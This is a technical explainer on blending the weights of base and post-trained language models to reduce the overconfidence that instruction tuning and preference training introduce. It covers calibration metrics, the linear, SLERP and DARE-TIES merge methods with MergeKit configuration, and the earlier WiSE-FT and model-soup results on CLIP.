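# Blending the weights of base and aligned language models to restore calibration

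## Calibration and what post-training does to it

Blending the weights of a base and an aligned language model takes little compute and can undo some of the overconfidence that models develop when they are trained to follow instructions. The two models are the same network before and after that training. The method averages each pair of corresponding weights and runs the result as a single model. This helps restore calibration, which is the agreement between the probability a model assigns to its answers and how often those answers are right.

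A developer makes the earlier version, the base model, by training a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A base model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are plausible continuations. The developer then trains the network further, on much less data, until it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. This second phase is called post-training, and it produces the instruct model.

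Post-training normally starts with instruction tuning, which most papers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Preference training comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which one they prefer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the language model to produce responses with high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. Some recent pipelines add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, for instance in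 mathematics, and rewards correct ones.

### Confidence, calibration and ranking

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it gives. A model is calibrated if, for each confidence level p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. For example, a calibrated model gets about 800 of 1,000 answers right when its confidence in each is 0.8. If only 600 are right, the model is overconfident.

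Researchers usually measure this by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the size of the groups:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here M is the number of groups, n_m the number of answers in group m, and N the number of answers in all. Take a hundred answers in three groups:

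| Answers in group | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.115. The third group is slightly underconfident, but ECE uses absolute gaps, so its gap adds to the total instead of offsetting the other two.

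A low ECE alone does not make confidence useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push ECE towards zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy on the test. In the example, all one hundred answers would have a confidence of 0.68, which would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

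Discrimination is the separate ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose a model answers ten questions, six correctly at confidence 0.99 and four wrongly at 0.95. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, but the average confidence is 0.974 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE is 0.374. A user who knew to set the cut-off at 0.97 could discard every error, but a user who took 0.95 at face value would expect only one in twenty answers at that level to be wrong, when in fact all four are.

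This kind of overconfidence is fairly easy to repair, for example by temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores by one fitted number. It is worse if post-training damages the ranking, so that confidence becomes less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Reading the confidence of a model

All of this presupposes a number to call the confidence, and there is more than one way to get it. On a multiple-choice question the standard method looks at the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D as the next token and rescales them to add up to one. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, write it as

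$$\hat p_j = \frac{P(j \mid x)}{P(A \mid x)+P(B \mid x)+P(C \mid x)+P(D \mid x)}$$

where x is the question with its options. If a model gives A 0.60, B 0.10, C 0.05 and D 0.05, with the remaining 0.20 on other tokens such as "Sure", then its answer is A and its confidence is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75.

The other approach is to ask the model directly. The experimenter shows it a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the token "true", which is called P(True). The experimenter can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or to pick from a scale from "very low" to "very high".

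These readings can differ greatly in calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested all of them on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, P(True) was very well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.02, but stated percentages had an ECE of 0.46, which makes them nearly useless as a measure of confidence.

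Part of the problem is that option probabilities must sum to one, while P(True) values from separate questions need not. The experimenters asked about all four options in turn, so only a quarter of the proposed answers were right, and the instruct version of the same Gemma model reached an ECE of 0.65. If the model was mostly overconfident, its average P(True) was about 0.9, so it must have accepted most of the wrong options along with the right ones.

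Measured confidence also depends on who appears to be speaking. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an identical answer from the model's turn in the conversation to the user's turn, P(True) fell by 16 percentage points on average. A calibration figure therefore means little unless we know how confidence was measured, and comparisons are trustworthy only when they keep that method fixed and change only the model.

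### The damage

Post-training makes calibration worse when confidence is measured the same way before and after. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open base models with their instruct versions, taking confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options. They ran the instruct versions twice, once on the plain prompt used for the base model and once inside the chat template, the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation.

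| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct (chat) | ECE, base | ECE, instruct (plain) | ECE, instruct (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
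| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat template added another 0.027, so about five-sixths of the increase comes from the change in weights. This matters for blending, which changes only the weights. The increase was also smaller for the larger model in each family.

The paper defines its ECE over all four options, but the reported figures probably cover only the top answer. For Gemma 3 4B, the instruct model's ECE of 0.42 is almost exactly one minus its accuracy, which is what a model that is nearly certain every time would get if ECE were computed on the top answer alone. The comparison along each row is valid under either definition.

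The loss of other abilities that comes with post-training is called the alignment tax. Here it includes calibration but not MMLU accuracy, which rose in all six pairs.

Multiple choice is a narrow test, and the best-known recent results on open questions come from *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested five pairs of base and instruct models on 22,267 trivia and factual questions. It measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and counted wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95. Instruct models gave 10 to 35 times as many of these confident wrong answers as their base models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.018 in the base model and 0.262 in the instruct model.

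The direction of the paper's result agrees with all the other evidence, but the exact figures deserve little trust because the paper's tables contradict each other. The count of confident errors for the Llama 3.1 8B base model is 38 in one table, 63 in another, and 23 in a third when summed over its two datasets. Accuracy falls after post-training in the main table but rises in the breakdown by dataset.

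Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the increase to the weights, but their counts don't support this. Removing the chat template eliminated about half of the extra confident errors in Mistral-7B and about 85% in Llama 3 8B. The template may therefore account for much more of the problem on open questions than on MMLU, and changing the weights doesn't remove the template.

### Which stage is to blame

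In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave an early answer to which part of post-training may harm calibration, though their answer now looks only half right. They instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B on two datasets, Alpaca, which was generated by a GPT model, and a set of conversations written by volunteers. Calibration generally got worse, and it kept getting worse with each pass through the data. Alpaca, the more repetitive dataset, harmed calibration more. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model and found no significant further loss of calibration.

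That second result doesn't show that full-strength RLHF is harmless to calibration. To save computation, the experiment used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, and the paper's instruction-tuning experiments had shown that LoRA limits the damage to calibration. The starting model was also already miscalibrated.

Others blame preference training for miscalibration. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to otherwise identical responses and found that reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, even when the response was bad. A model trained on such a reward learns to state high confidence regardless of the quality of its answer. In their experiments, PPO raised ECE and lowered AUROC relative to the instruction-tuned starting point, so confidence became both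 less calibrated and worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Xiao and colleagues point to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer response 1 to response 2, a faithful model would split its probability between them 70 to 30, but RLHF and DPO make the model favor response 1 much more strongly, and this bias carries over to how it chooses between options on an exam question. The four aligned models they tested had ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20, but this range is not typical of aligned models because they chose those four partly for their poor calibration.

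*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful account of why the training stages should differ in calibration. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. If a model puts 70% on its leading answer over many questions but is right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by taking some probability away from the leading answer whenever that answer stands at 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this type would lower its loss. They then assume, plausibly but without a full proof, that long pretraining has already made all the easy corrections.

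Preference training does not minimise this loss, so nothing in it protects calibration. Instruction tuning does minimise it. In the one lineage tested, built on Mistral-7B, the instruction-tuned model stayed fairly well calibrated, but the DPO model did not.

This is probably compatible with Zhu's result, because the theory guarantees calibration only on data like the training data, and fifty thousand similar-looking synthetic instructions are not much like an MMLU exam. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) gives a related explanation, that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse, which worsens its calibration on unfamiliar data.

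An experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) is consistent with the same interpretation. It used three copies of the instruct model Qwen3-4B, trained on identical data with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO respectively. SFT gave an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, while reinforcement learning gave an ECE of 0.135 and an AUROC of 0.809. DPO's results were similar to reinforcement learning's. The training data covered the same benchmark tasks as the test, so these are the most favourable conditions for SFT.

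Huang and colleagues give the only stage-by-stage count of confident errors across a complete modern pipeline, Tulu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe for Llama 3.1 8B. The count rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. These counts exaggerate the harm because confident correct answers also increased. A fairer measure is the share of answers at 0.95 confidence or above that were wrong. Calculated from the same table, it is about 4%, 8%, 12% and 13% at the four stages. The base model's 4% is about right for that level of confidence. Each later stage raised the share, with SFT and DPO adding roughly equal amounts.

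The work of 2025 and 2026 therefore mostly links the loss of calibration to preference training and reinforcement learning. It doesn't rule out harm from instruction tuning (SFT), whose effect seems to depend on how closely its data resemble the questions the model is later asked. This affects which model to blend with the aligned one. The instruction-tuned checkpoint already follows instructions, and it may be calibrated well enough if SFT did little harm. If SFT did substantial harm, as it seems to have done in Tulu 3, the base model is the only one from before the damage.

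## How the weights of two checkpoints are blended

Whichever earlier model a developer picks, the blending itself is the same short calculation. It needs two checkpoints, meaning saved copies of a model's weights, with the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The later checkpoint must also descend from the earlier one by further training. Each weight in the blend is then a weighted average of its two counterparts:

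$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1$$

Here θ₀ is all the weights of the earlier checkpoint, θ₁ is all the weights of the later one, and the mixing coefficient λ is between 0 and 1. The formula returns the earlier checkpoint at λ = 0 and the later one at λ = 1. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) used this formula on image classifiers in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, with the letter α for the coefficient. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) applied it to the calibration of language models in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, the main study of the subject.

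Rearranging the terms gives an equivalent form:

$$\theta_\lambda = \theta_0 + \lambda\,\tau, \qquad \tau = \theta_1 - \theta_0$$

The difference τ, called the task vector, is the total change that later training made to the weights. Blending keeps a fraction λ of that change. The table shows the calculation for four made-up weights.

| Weight | Base | Instruct | Task vector | Blend, λ = 0.25 | Blend, λ = 0.5 |
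|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0222 | +0.0012 | 0.0213 | 0.0216 |
| 2 | −0.0340 | −0.0344 | −0.0004 | −0.0341 | −0.0342 |
| 3 | 0.0080 | 0.0072 | −0.0008 | 0.0078 | 0.0076 |
| 4 | −0.0008 | 0.0008 | +0.0016 | −0.0004 | 0.0000 |

A real model has billions of rows like these. The changes in the example are realistic in size. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that supervised fine-tuning usually changes a weight by no more than 0.002.

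Each weight changes linearly with λ, but the model's outputs don't, because a neural network is not a linear function of its weights. Wortsman and colleagues point out one exception. If fine-tuning changed only the last, linear layer of a classifier, averaging the weights gives exactly the same scores as running both models and averaging their outputs. If training changed all the layers, the blended model computes a new function, which could in principle perform much worse than either original model.

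### Why the average of two networks works at all

Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging all the layers of two unrelated networks typically produces a network no better than one with random weights.

One reason averaging weights can fail is that the order of the hidden units in a network is arbitrary. Suppose network A takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden units. Unit 1 computes max(0, x₁), unit 2 computes max(0, x₂), and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. Network B has the same units in the opposite order and outputs unit 2 minus unit 1, so A and B compute the same function. If we average their weights, both hidden units compute max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/2). The output weights, which are +1 and −1 in A and −1 and +1 in B, average to zero, so the blended network outputs 0 for every input.

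Networks trained from different random starting points can differ by this kind of reshuffling in every layer. Some methods look for a reordering that lines the units up before averaging. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) survey these methods in *Arcee's MergeKit* and conclude that they have been less widely adopted and less successful than merging models that share a starting point.

A fine-tuned checkpoint mostly avoids the problem because its training began from its parent's weights. Unit 1 of the instruct model is a slightly altered version of unit 1 of the base model. Researchers call two trained networks linearly mode connected when the error stays low all along the straight line between their weights. Earlier work had found this between two fine-tunings of the same model, and Wortsman and colleagues found it between a pretrained image model and its fine-tuned version.

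This is an empirical regularity, and no theorem tells us how far training can go before blending stops working. Hu and colleagues take it from earlier work and don't measure it directly, but their results are a reasonable check. They tested blends of Gemma 3 12B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with ten options per question. The base model got 42.4% of the questions right and the instruct model 39.8%. All nine blends from λ = 0.1 to 0.9 scored between 41.4% and 44.3%, so accuracy does not dip in the middle, where blends of unrelated networks would collapse. Performance does collapse past λ = 1, where the formula extrapolates beyond the instruct model.

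### Spherical interpolation

Hu and colleagues did not use the plain average for their main results. They used spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which Ken Shoemake published in 1985 as a way to animate rotations in computer graphics. SLERP treats the two sets of weights as arrows from the origin and moves along the arc between their tips, where linear interpolation cuts straight across. If Ω is the angle between the arrows, then

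$$\mathrm{slerp}(\theta_0,\theta_1;\lambda)=\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_0+\frac{\sin(\lambda\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_1, \qquad \cos\Omega=\frac{\theta_0\cdot\theta_1}{\lVert\theta_0\rVert\,\lVert\theta_1\rVert}$$

The motive is that a straight cut makes the arrow shorter. Take two arrows of the same length r. The squared length of their linear midpoint is

$$\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0+\theta_1)\right\rVert^2=\frac{r^2(1+\cos\Omega)}{2}=r^2\cos^2\frac{\Omega}{2}$$

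so the midpoint has length r cos(Ω/2), while the SLERP midpoint keeps the full length r. At a right angle the linear midpoint is 29% too short, which could well matter. At 10 degrees the factor is cos 5° = 0.9962, and the linear midpoint is only about 0.4% shorter than the spherical one. In terms of the formula, SLERP gives each parent a coefficient of 0.5019 where the plain average gives it 0.5.

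The two midpoints also point in exactly the same direction. Away from the middle, the directions differ slightly, by about 0.005 degrees at λ = 0.25 when the angle between the two weight vectors is 10 degrees.

An angle of 10 degrees would be fairly large for two checkpoints. If both weight vectors have length r, their difference has length 2r sin 5°, or about 0.17r, so post-training would have to change the weights by about a sixth of their length. Yu and colleagues describe the changes made by supervised fine-tuning as minimal, so real angles are probably smaller. The smaller the angle, the closer SLERP comes to the plain average.

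As the geometry predicts, SLERP and linear blending give similar results. Across the nine blends of Gemma 3 12B, the two versions never differ by more than 0.2 points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro or 0.002 in ECE. When Goddard and colleagues merged two models derived from Llama 2 7B, its chat version and the medical model Meditron, the two methods came within 0.3 points of each other on five of six benchmarks and within 0.5 on the sixth. That comparison gives little support to the same paper's claim that the success of SLERP shows that a spherical path often has a lower loss barrier than the straight line.

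There is one place where the methods seem to come apart, and it is a useful warning about the data. IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "write at least 400 words". On it, the blends of Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, scored as follows in the experiments of Hu and colleagues:

| λ | SLERP | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40.7% | 43.3% |
| 0.4 | 44.9% | 27.0% |
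| 0.5 | 51.4% | 50.1% |
| 0.6 | 53.4% | 32.7% |
| 0.7 | 55.8% | 34.0% |

The geometry could not produce an 18-point gap at 0.4 that vanishes at 0.5 and returns at 0.6, and on MMLU-Pro the same pairs of blends agree to within about 0.1 points. The results for the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B are even stranger. At λ = 0.5, its SLERP and linear blends have identical accuracy and ECE, to the last printed digit, on all three benchmarks where Hu and colleagues measured calibration, yet they score 24.8% and 20.0% on IFEval. Hu and colleagues don't discuss these discrepancies, which more likely come from the text generation or the scoring than from the weights. A difference of a few IFEval points between two neighbouring blends is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

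### DARE-TIES with a single task vector

The third method in the study is more complicated, and other researchers designed it for a different problem. Someone can combine a mathematics model and a coding model, for example, by adding both task vectors to the models' common base. The two vectors may change the same weight in opposite directions, and TIES and DARE are two ways to limit that interference.

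TIES first trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes and setting the rest to zero. It then chooses a sign for each weight, based on whether the models together moved it up or down. Finally, it averages only the changes that have that sign.

DARE, the method of Yu and colleagues, drops changes at random. It sets each entry of the task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1−p). The average over many random draws is unchanged:

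$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau_i] = p\cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot\frac{\tau_i}{1-p} = \tau_i$$

Each unit in a network sums over many weights, so its output stays roughly the same too. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of performance. Without the rescaling, deleting only 30% or 40% of the changes made the models noticeably worse.

DARE-TIES combines the two methods. In MergeKit, the software Hu and colleagues used, it replaces TIES's trimming by magnitude with DARE's random dropping and keeps the vote on signs.

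A blend of a base model with its own instruct model has only one task vector, so the sign election in TIES has no conflicts to resolve. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) merged one language model into one vision-language model with plain TIES in MergeKit, and reports that the sign election had no effect there either. With a single task vector, DARE-TIES therefore reduces to random dropping, rescaling and multiplication by λ.

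Suppose that p = 0.5 and the random draw removes the changes to weights 1 and 3 in the four-weight example. The changes to weights 2 and 4 double, to −0.0008 and +0.0032. At λ = 0.5 the blend adds half of each change, so weights 2 and 4 reach their instruct values while weights 1 and 3 stay at their base values. Each weight therefore comes entirely from one model or the other, with equal probability. At λ = 0.8, weights 2 and 4 would move 1.6 times the distance from base to instruct, well past their instruct values, to compensate for the weights that didn't move.

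So on this line DARE-TIES is the linear blend plus random noise that grows with p. Hu and colleagues use it to check that their results are robust across merging algorithms, but the check is weaker than a comparison of three methods suggests, because all three give almost the same weights apart from this noise. They don't report the density (the share of changes kept, 1−p) and say they did not search over it. It was probably below 1, because at a density of 1 DARE-TIES would be identical to linear blending, and on Gemma 3 12B its MMLU-Pro accuracy differs from the linear blend's by up to 0.9 points, several times the gap between linear and SLERP. The DARE-TIES blends are mostly slightly worse.

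MergeKit has an option that can silently break this configuration by rescaling the merged models' coefficients to add up to one. If the instruct model is the only one listed, with a coefficient of 0.3, the option divides 0.3 by itself, and the blend gets the whole task vector instead of 30% of it. The results of Hu and colleagues change steadily with λ, so their coefficients clearly took effect.

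### Doing it in practice

MergeKit is an open-source library from the company Arcee. The user writes a short configuration file that names the models, the method and the coefficients. A linear blend at λ = 0.7 looks roughly like this:

```yaml
merge_method: linear
models:
  - model: path/to/base
    parameters:
      weight: 0.3
  - model: path/to/instruct
    parameters:
      weight: 0.7
dtype: bfloat16
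tokenizer:
  source: path/to/instruct
chat_template: auto
```

For SLERP, the user names the base model separately and gives a single number, t, which is the same as λ. The coefficient can also vary from layer to layer, though Hu and colleagues used one value for all layers.

Blending takes little computation and requires no training or data. MergeKit loads only the few blocks of weights it needs at a time, so according to Goddard and colleagues it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. The finished blend takes the same amount of computation to run as either parent, whereas averaging the outputs of the two models would mean running both for every token. The user does need both sets of weights, so outsiders cannot blend a model they can reach only through an API, or an open model whose developer released the instruct version but not the base.

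Most mistakes in blending involve the vocabulary. The tokenizer splits text into numbered tokens, and the model has a row of weights, called an embedding, for each one. Post-training often adds special tokens, such as those marking where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and the base model may have no rows for these. According to its documentation, Arcee's *mergekit* currently blends the two models' rows when both have a token. When only one does, it copies that row to the other model before blending, so the row comes through unchanged.

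Blending can cause a problem when the developer reserved slots for special tokens before pretraining but first used them in post-training. The base model then has embedding rows for these tokens that it never learned to use, and at λ = 0.5 they make up half of the blended rows. A user can avoid this by telling MergeKit to take the rows for these tokens from the instruct model alone. According to the 2024 version of Arcee's *mergekit* documentation, when the user specified no tokenizer, MergeKit by default cut the embedding tables down to the size of the smallest one in the merge. That would remove the instruct model's special tokens if they had been added at the end of the table.

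The user must also choose a chat template for the blend, normally the instruct model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template by itself makes calibration worse, and changing λ doesn't remove this effect because the template is part of the input.

Rounding also introduces small errors. Hu and colleagues ran all their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.034, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00024 apart. Weight 2 in the example changes by only 0.0004 as λ goes from 0 to 1, so moving λ in steps of 0.1 produces only about three different stored values. The errors go in both directions and should largely cancel over billions of weights, and the smooth accuracy curves on MMLU-Pro suggest that they do. It still makes sense to average at higher precision and round once at the end.

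### Which two checkpoints

The formula works for any two connected checkpoints. Researchers have looked at several pairs, and the same λ means something different in each.

Hu and colleagues blend a pretrained base model with its finished instruct model. They use "instruction tuning" for any kind of post-training, so their task vector contains the instruction tuning, the preference training and whatever else the developer did. Yong Lin and colleagues, in earlier work on the alignment tax, blended the models from before and after RLHF. There the earlier checkpoint has already had its instruction tuning. If τ_S is the change made by supervised fine-tuning and τ_R the change made by RLHF, the two kinds of blend are

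$$\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\tau_S + \lambda\,\tau_R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_{\text{base}} + \tau_S + \lambda\,\tau_R$$

A blend of the first kind at λ = 0.5 removes half of the weight change from post-training, including half of the change that taught the model to answer questions. At the same λ, a blend of the second kind keeps the full change from supervised fine-tuning and removes half of the change from RLHF. It can't undo miscalibration that came from the fine-tuning, which would be a limitation for a model like Tulu 3. Results from one kind of blend therefore don't carry over to the other, even at the same λ.

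A base model could also be blended with a version of it that has trained on its own output. In this kind of self-improvement, the model writes answers, some procedure selects or corrects them, and the model trains on the result, often for several rounds. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) studied three self-improvement methods and found that models became more overconfident as the rounds went on. Two of the three only prompt the model, so there would be nothing to blend. The third tunes the model, and its task vector would normally grow with the number of rounds. The same λ would then leave a larger change in place after ten rounds than after two, so a λ that suits an early round may not suit a late one.

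Other methods apply the same arithmetic to models that were not fine-tuned from one another. Rewarded Soups averages several models fine-tuned from the same starting point on different rewards. Param∆ adds the task vector of an old instruct model to a newer version of the base, to avoid repeating the post-training. Hu and colleagues note that one could also blend an instruct model with a newer version of its base, but they did not try it.

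## Earlier results: image classifiers and models before and after RLHF

This kind of blending became popular through experiments on the accuracy of image classifiers. Fine-tuning had made the classifiers better at one kind of picture and worse at others, and averaging in the original model's weights undid the damage. Researchers later used the method on language models to recover abilities that RLHF had weakened. These studies show how well blending can reverse damage from training, but they provide very little evidence about calibration, and the one direct test was discouraging.

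### Fine-tuning CLIP and blending it back

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and captions from the web. It has one network for images and one for text, and training pushed their outputs together for matching images and captions. As a result, CLIP can classify images without any training on the categories. To sort photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard benchmark, the user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP picks the caption that best matches each photograph. Used this way, CLIP is called the zero-shot model.

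Fine-tuning CLIP on labelled ImageNet photographs makes it much better at ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on five related test sets not used in the fine-tuning: a fresh re-creation of the ImageNet test, artistic renditions, sketches, objects in varied scenes, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural images that an older classifier got wrong. Accuracy rose on the re-creation, which closely resembles ImageNet, and fell on the other four. They then blended the weights of the fine-tuned and zero-shot models, a method they called WiSE-FT. The table shows the accuracy of their main CLIP model at some of the 21 coefficients they tried.

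| λ | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6% | 73.3% | 77.6% |
| 0.1 | 80.4% | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| 0.4 | 86.2% | 77.3% | 80.7% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 68.6% | 65.4% |

At λ = 0.4, the blend matches the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. On the shifted sets, it beats the fine-tuned model by 8.7 points and the zero-shot model by 4. Choosing between the two models at random for each image would score halfway between them, at 81.4% on ImageNet and about 71% on the shifted sets. The blend at λ = 0.5 scores 5 to 6 points higher than that on both.

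The paper's main claim is a gain of 4 to 6 points under shift over prior work, along with 1.6 points on ImageNet. Those figures match the difference between the blend and a model with only its last layer fine-tuned, which scored 85.2% on ImageNet and 72.6% on the shifted sets. Compared with full fine-tuning, the blend at λ = 0.5 gains less on ImageNet (0.6 points) and more under shift (8.3 points).

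Blending can help even when one of the models is bad at the task. On a benchmark of satellite images, zero-shot CLIP got only 28% right and the fine-tuned model 73.3%. An equal blend scored 0.3 points below the fine-tuned model on that test but raised accuracy in the worst-performing region, on images from a later period, from 46.0% to 49.5%. The zero-shot model was also poor at recognising wildlife, and there the blend beat the fine-tuned model at both familiar and new locations. This is mildly encouraging for language models, since a base model is also bad at much of what models learn in post-training.

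Wortsman and colleagues recommend λ = 0.5 when the user has no other information. For the two CLIP models they examined most closely, the best λ improved the average of ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted sets by at most 0.4 points over this default. The default worked less well for other models. On ImageNet, it scored 1.9 points below the fine-tuned model for ALIGN, a similar model from Google, and 2.5 points below for a model pretrained on labelled photographs. BASIC-L, another model of the CLIP type, was already very good on the shifted sets before fine-tuning. On those sets, the equal blend did slightly worse than the zero-shot model, and the best λ was between 0.1 and 0.2.

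The experiments also showed that a developer could easily miss the damage. Two fine-tuning runs whose learning rates differed by a factor of ten ended up only 0.3 points apart on ImageNet, but as much as 8 points apart under distribution shift. A developer could miss the loss of calibration in language models in the same way, since post-training made calibration worse while raising accuracy on MMLU.

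As ways of limiting the damage, lower learning rates, shorter training and a penalty on the distance from the original weights all fell short of the curve that blending produces as λ varies. The only methods that reached it also averaged weights, for example by keeping a running average of the model during fine-tuning. Blending is also easier to tune, because trying a new λ requires no new training run.

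### Why blending the last layer averages the outputs

Part of the reason blending works is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the last layer. The rest of the network turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), its features, and this part is identical in both models. The last layer is a matrix W with one column per category, and a category's score is the product of the features with its column. For a blend,

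$$g(x)^\top\big[(1-\lambda)W_0+\lambda W_1\big]=(1-\lambda)\,g(x)^\top W_0+\lambda\,g(x)^\top W_1$$

The left side is the blended model's score, and the right side is the weighted average of the two models' scores. They are equal because both models have the same features and the score is linear in W.

Suppose an image has features (2, 1) and the categories are lemon and orange. The zero-shot columns are (1, 0.5) for lemon and (0.5, 0.5) for orange, which give scores of 2.5 and 1.5. The fine-tuned columns are (0.5, 0) and (2, 1), which give scores of 1 and 5. At λ = 0.5, the blended columns are (0.75, 0.25) and (1.25, 0.75), which give scores of 1.75 and 3.25, halfway between the two models' scores.

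In this example the zero-shot model puts lemon ahead by 1 point and the fine-tuned model puts orange ahead by 4, so the blend chooses orange. With equal weights, the blend follows the model with the larger margin when the two disagree. This helps only if models have larger margins where they are more accurate, and Wortsman and colleagues found that these models mostly did. The fine-tuned classifier had the larger average margin on ImageNet, and the zero-shot one did under shift. When they disagreed, the blend chose the fine-tuned answer more often on ImageNet and the zero-shot answer more often on the shifted sets, except the re-creation of ImageNet.

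The scale of the scores therefore matters too. If one model's scores were all ten times as large, the blend would follow that model in almost every disagreement, whether or not it was right. This may be why the experimenters applied temperature scaling to the zero-shot version of ALIGN before blending it.

When fine-tuning changes every layer, the features differ between the two models and the equation above fails. The output average still comes out exactly if the scores f change linearly along the line between the two sets of weights. In that case

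$$f(\theta_\lambda)=f(\theta_0)+\lambda\,\nabla f(\theta_0)^\top(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

and setting λ = 1 shows that the gradient term is just f(θ₁) − f(θ₀). Substituting this gives (1−λ)f(θ₀) + λf(θ₁), the average of the outputs. The assumption is more plausible for fine-tuning than for the early part of training, but it isn't exact. In the CLIP experiments, averaging the weights and averaging the outputs both gave good trade-offs that differed somewhat.

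### The one test of calibration

The margins in the WiSE-FT experiments come from raw scores and don't measure whether a classifier that is 90% confident is right 90% of the time. The paper reports no ECE for its blends. Averaging the outputs of several networks is a well-established way to improve calibration, so one might expect averaging weights to do the same.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested that expectation in *Model soups*. They fine-tuned many models, here called siblings, separately from the same pretrained network and averaged their weights, leaving out the pretrained network. In their main experiment with CLIP, they fine-tuned 72 siblings with random settings and ranked them by accuracy on held-out images. They then went down the list, adding each model to the average only if accuracy on those images did not fall.

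This procedure kept 5 of the 72 models. Their average scored 81.0% on ImageNet and 50.8% on the five shifted sets, compared with 80.4% and 47.8% for the best single sibling. Averaging the siblings' outputs gave almost the same results, 81.2% and 50.8%. Averaging the weights of all 72 models gave 80.0% on ImageNet, slightly worse than the best sibling.

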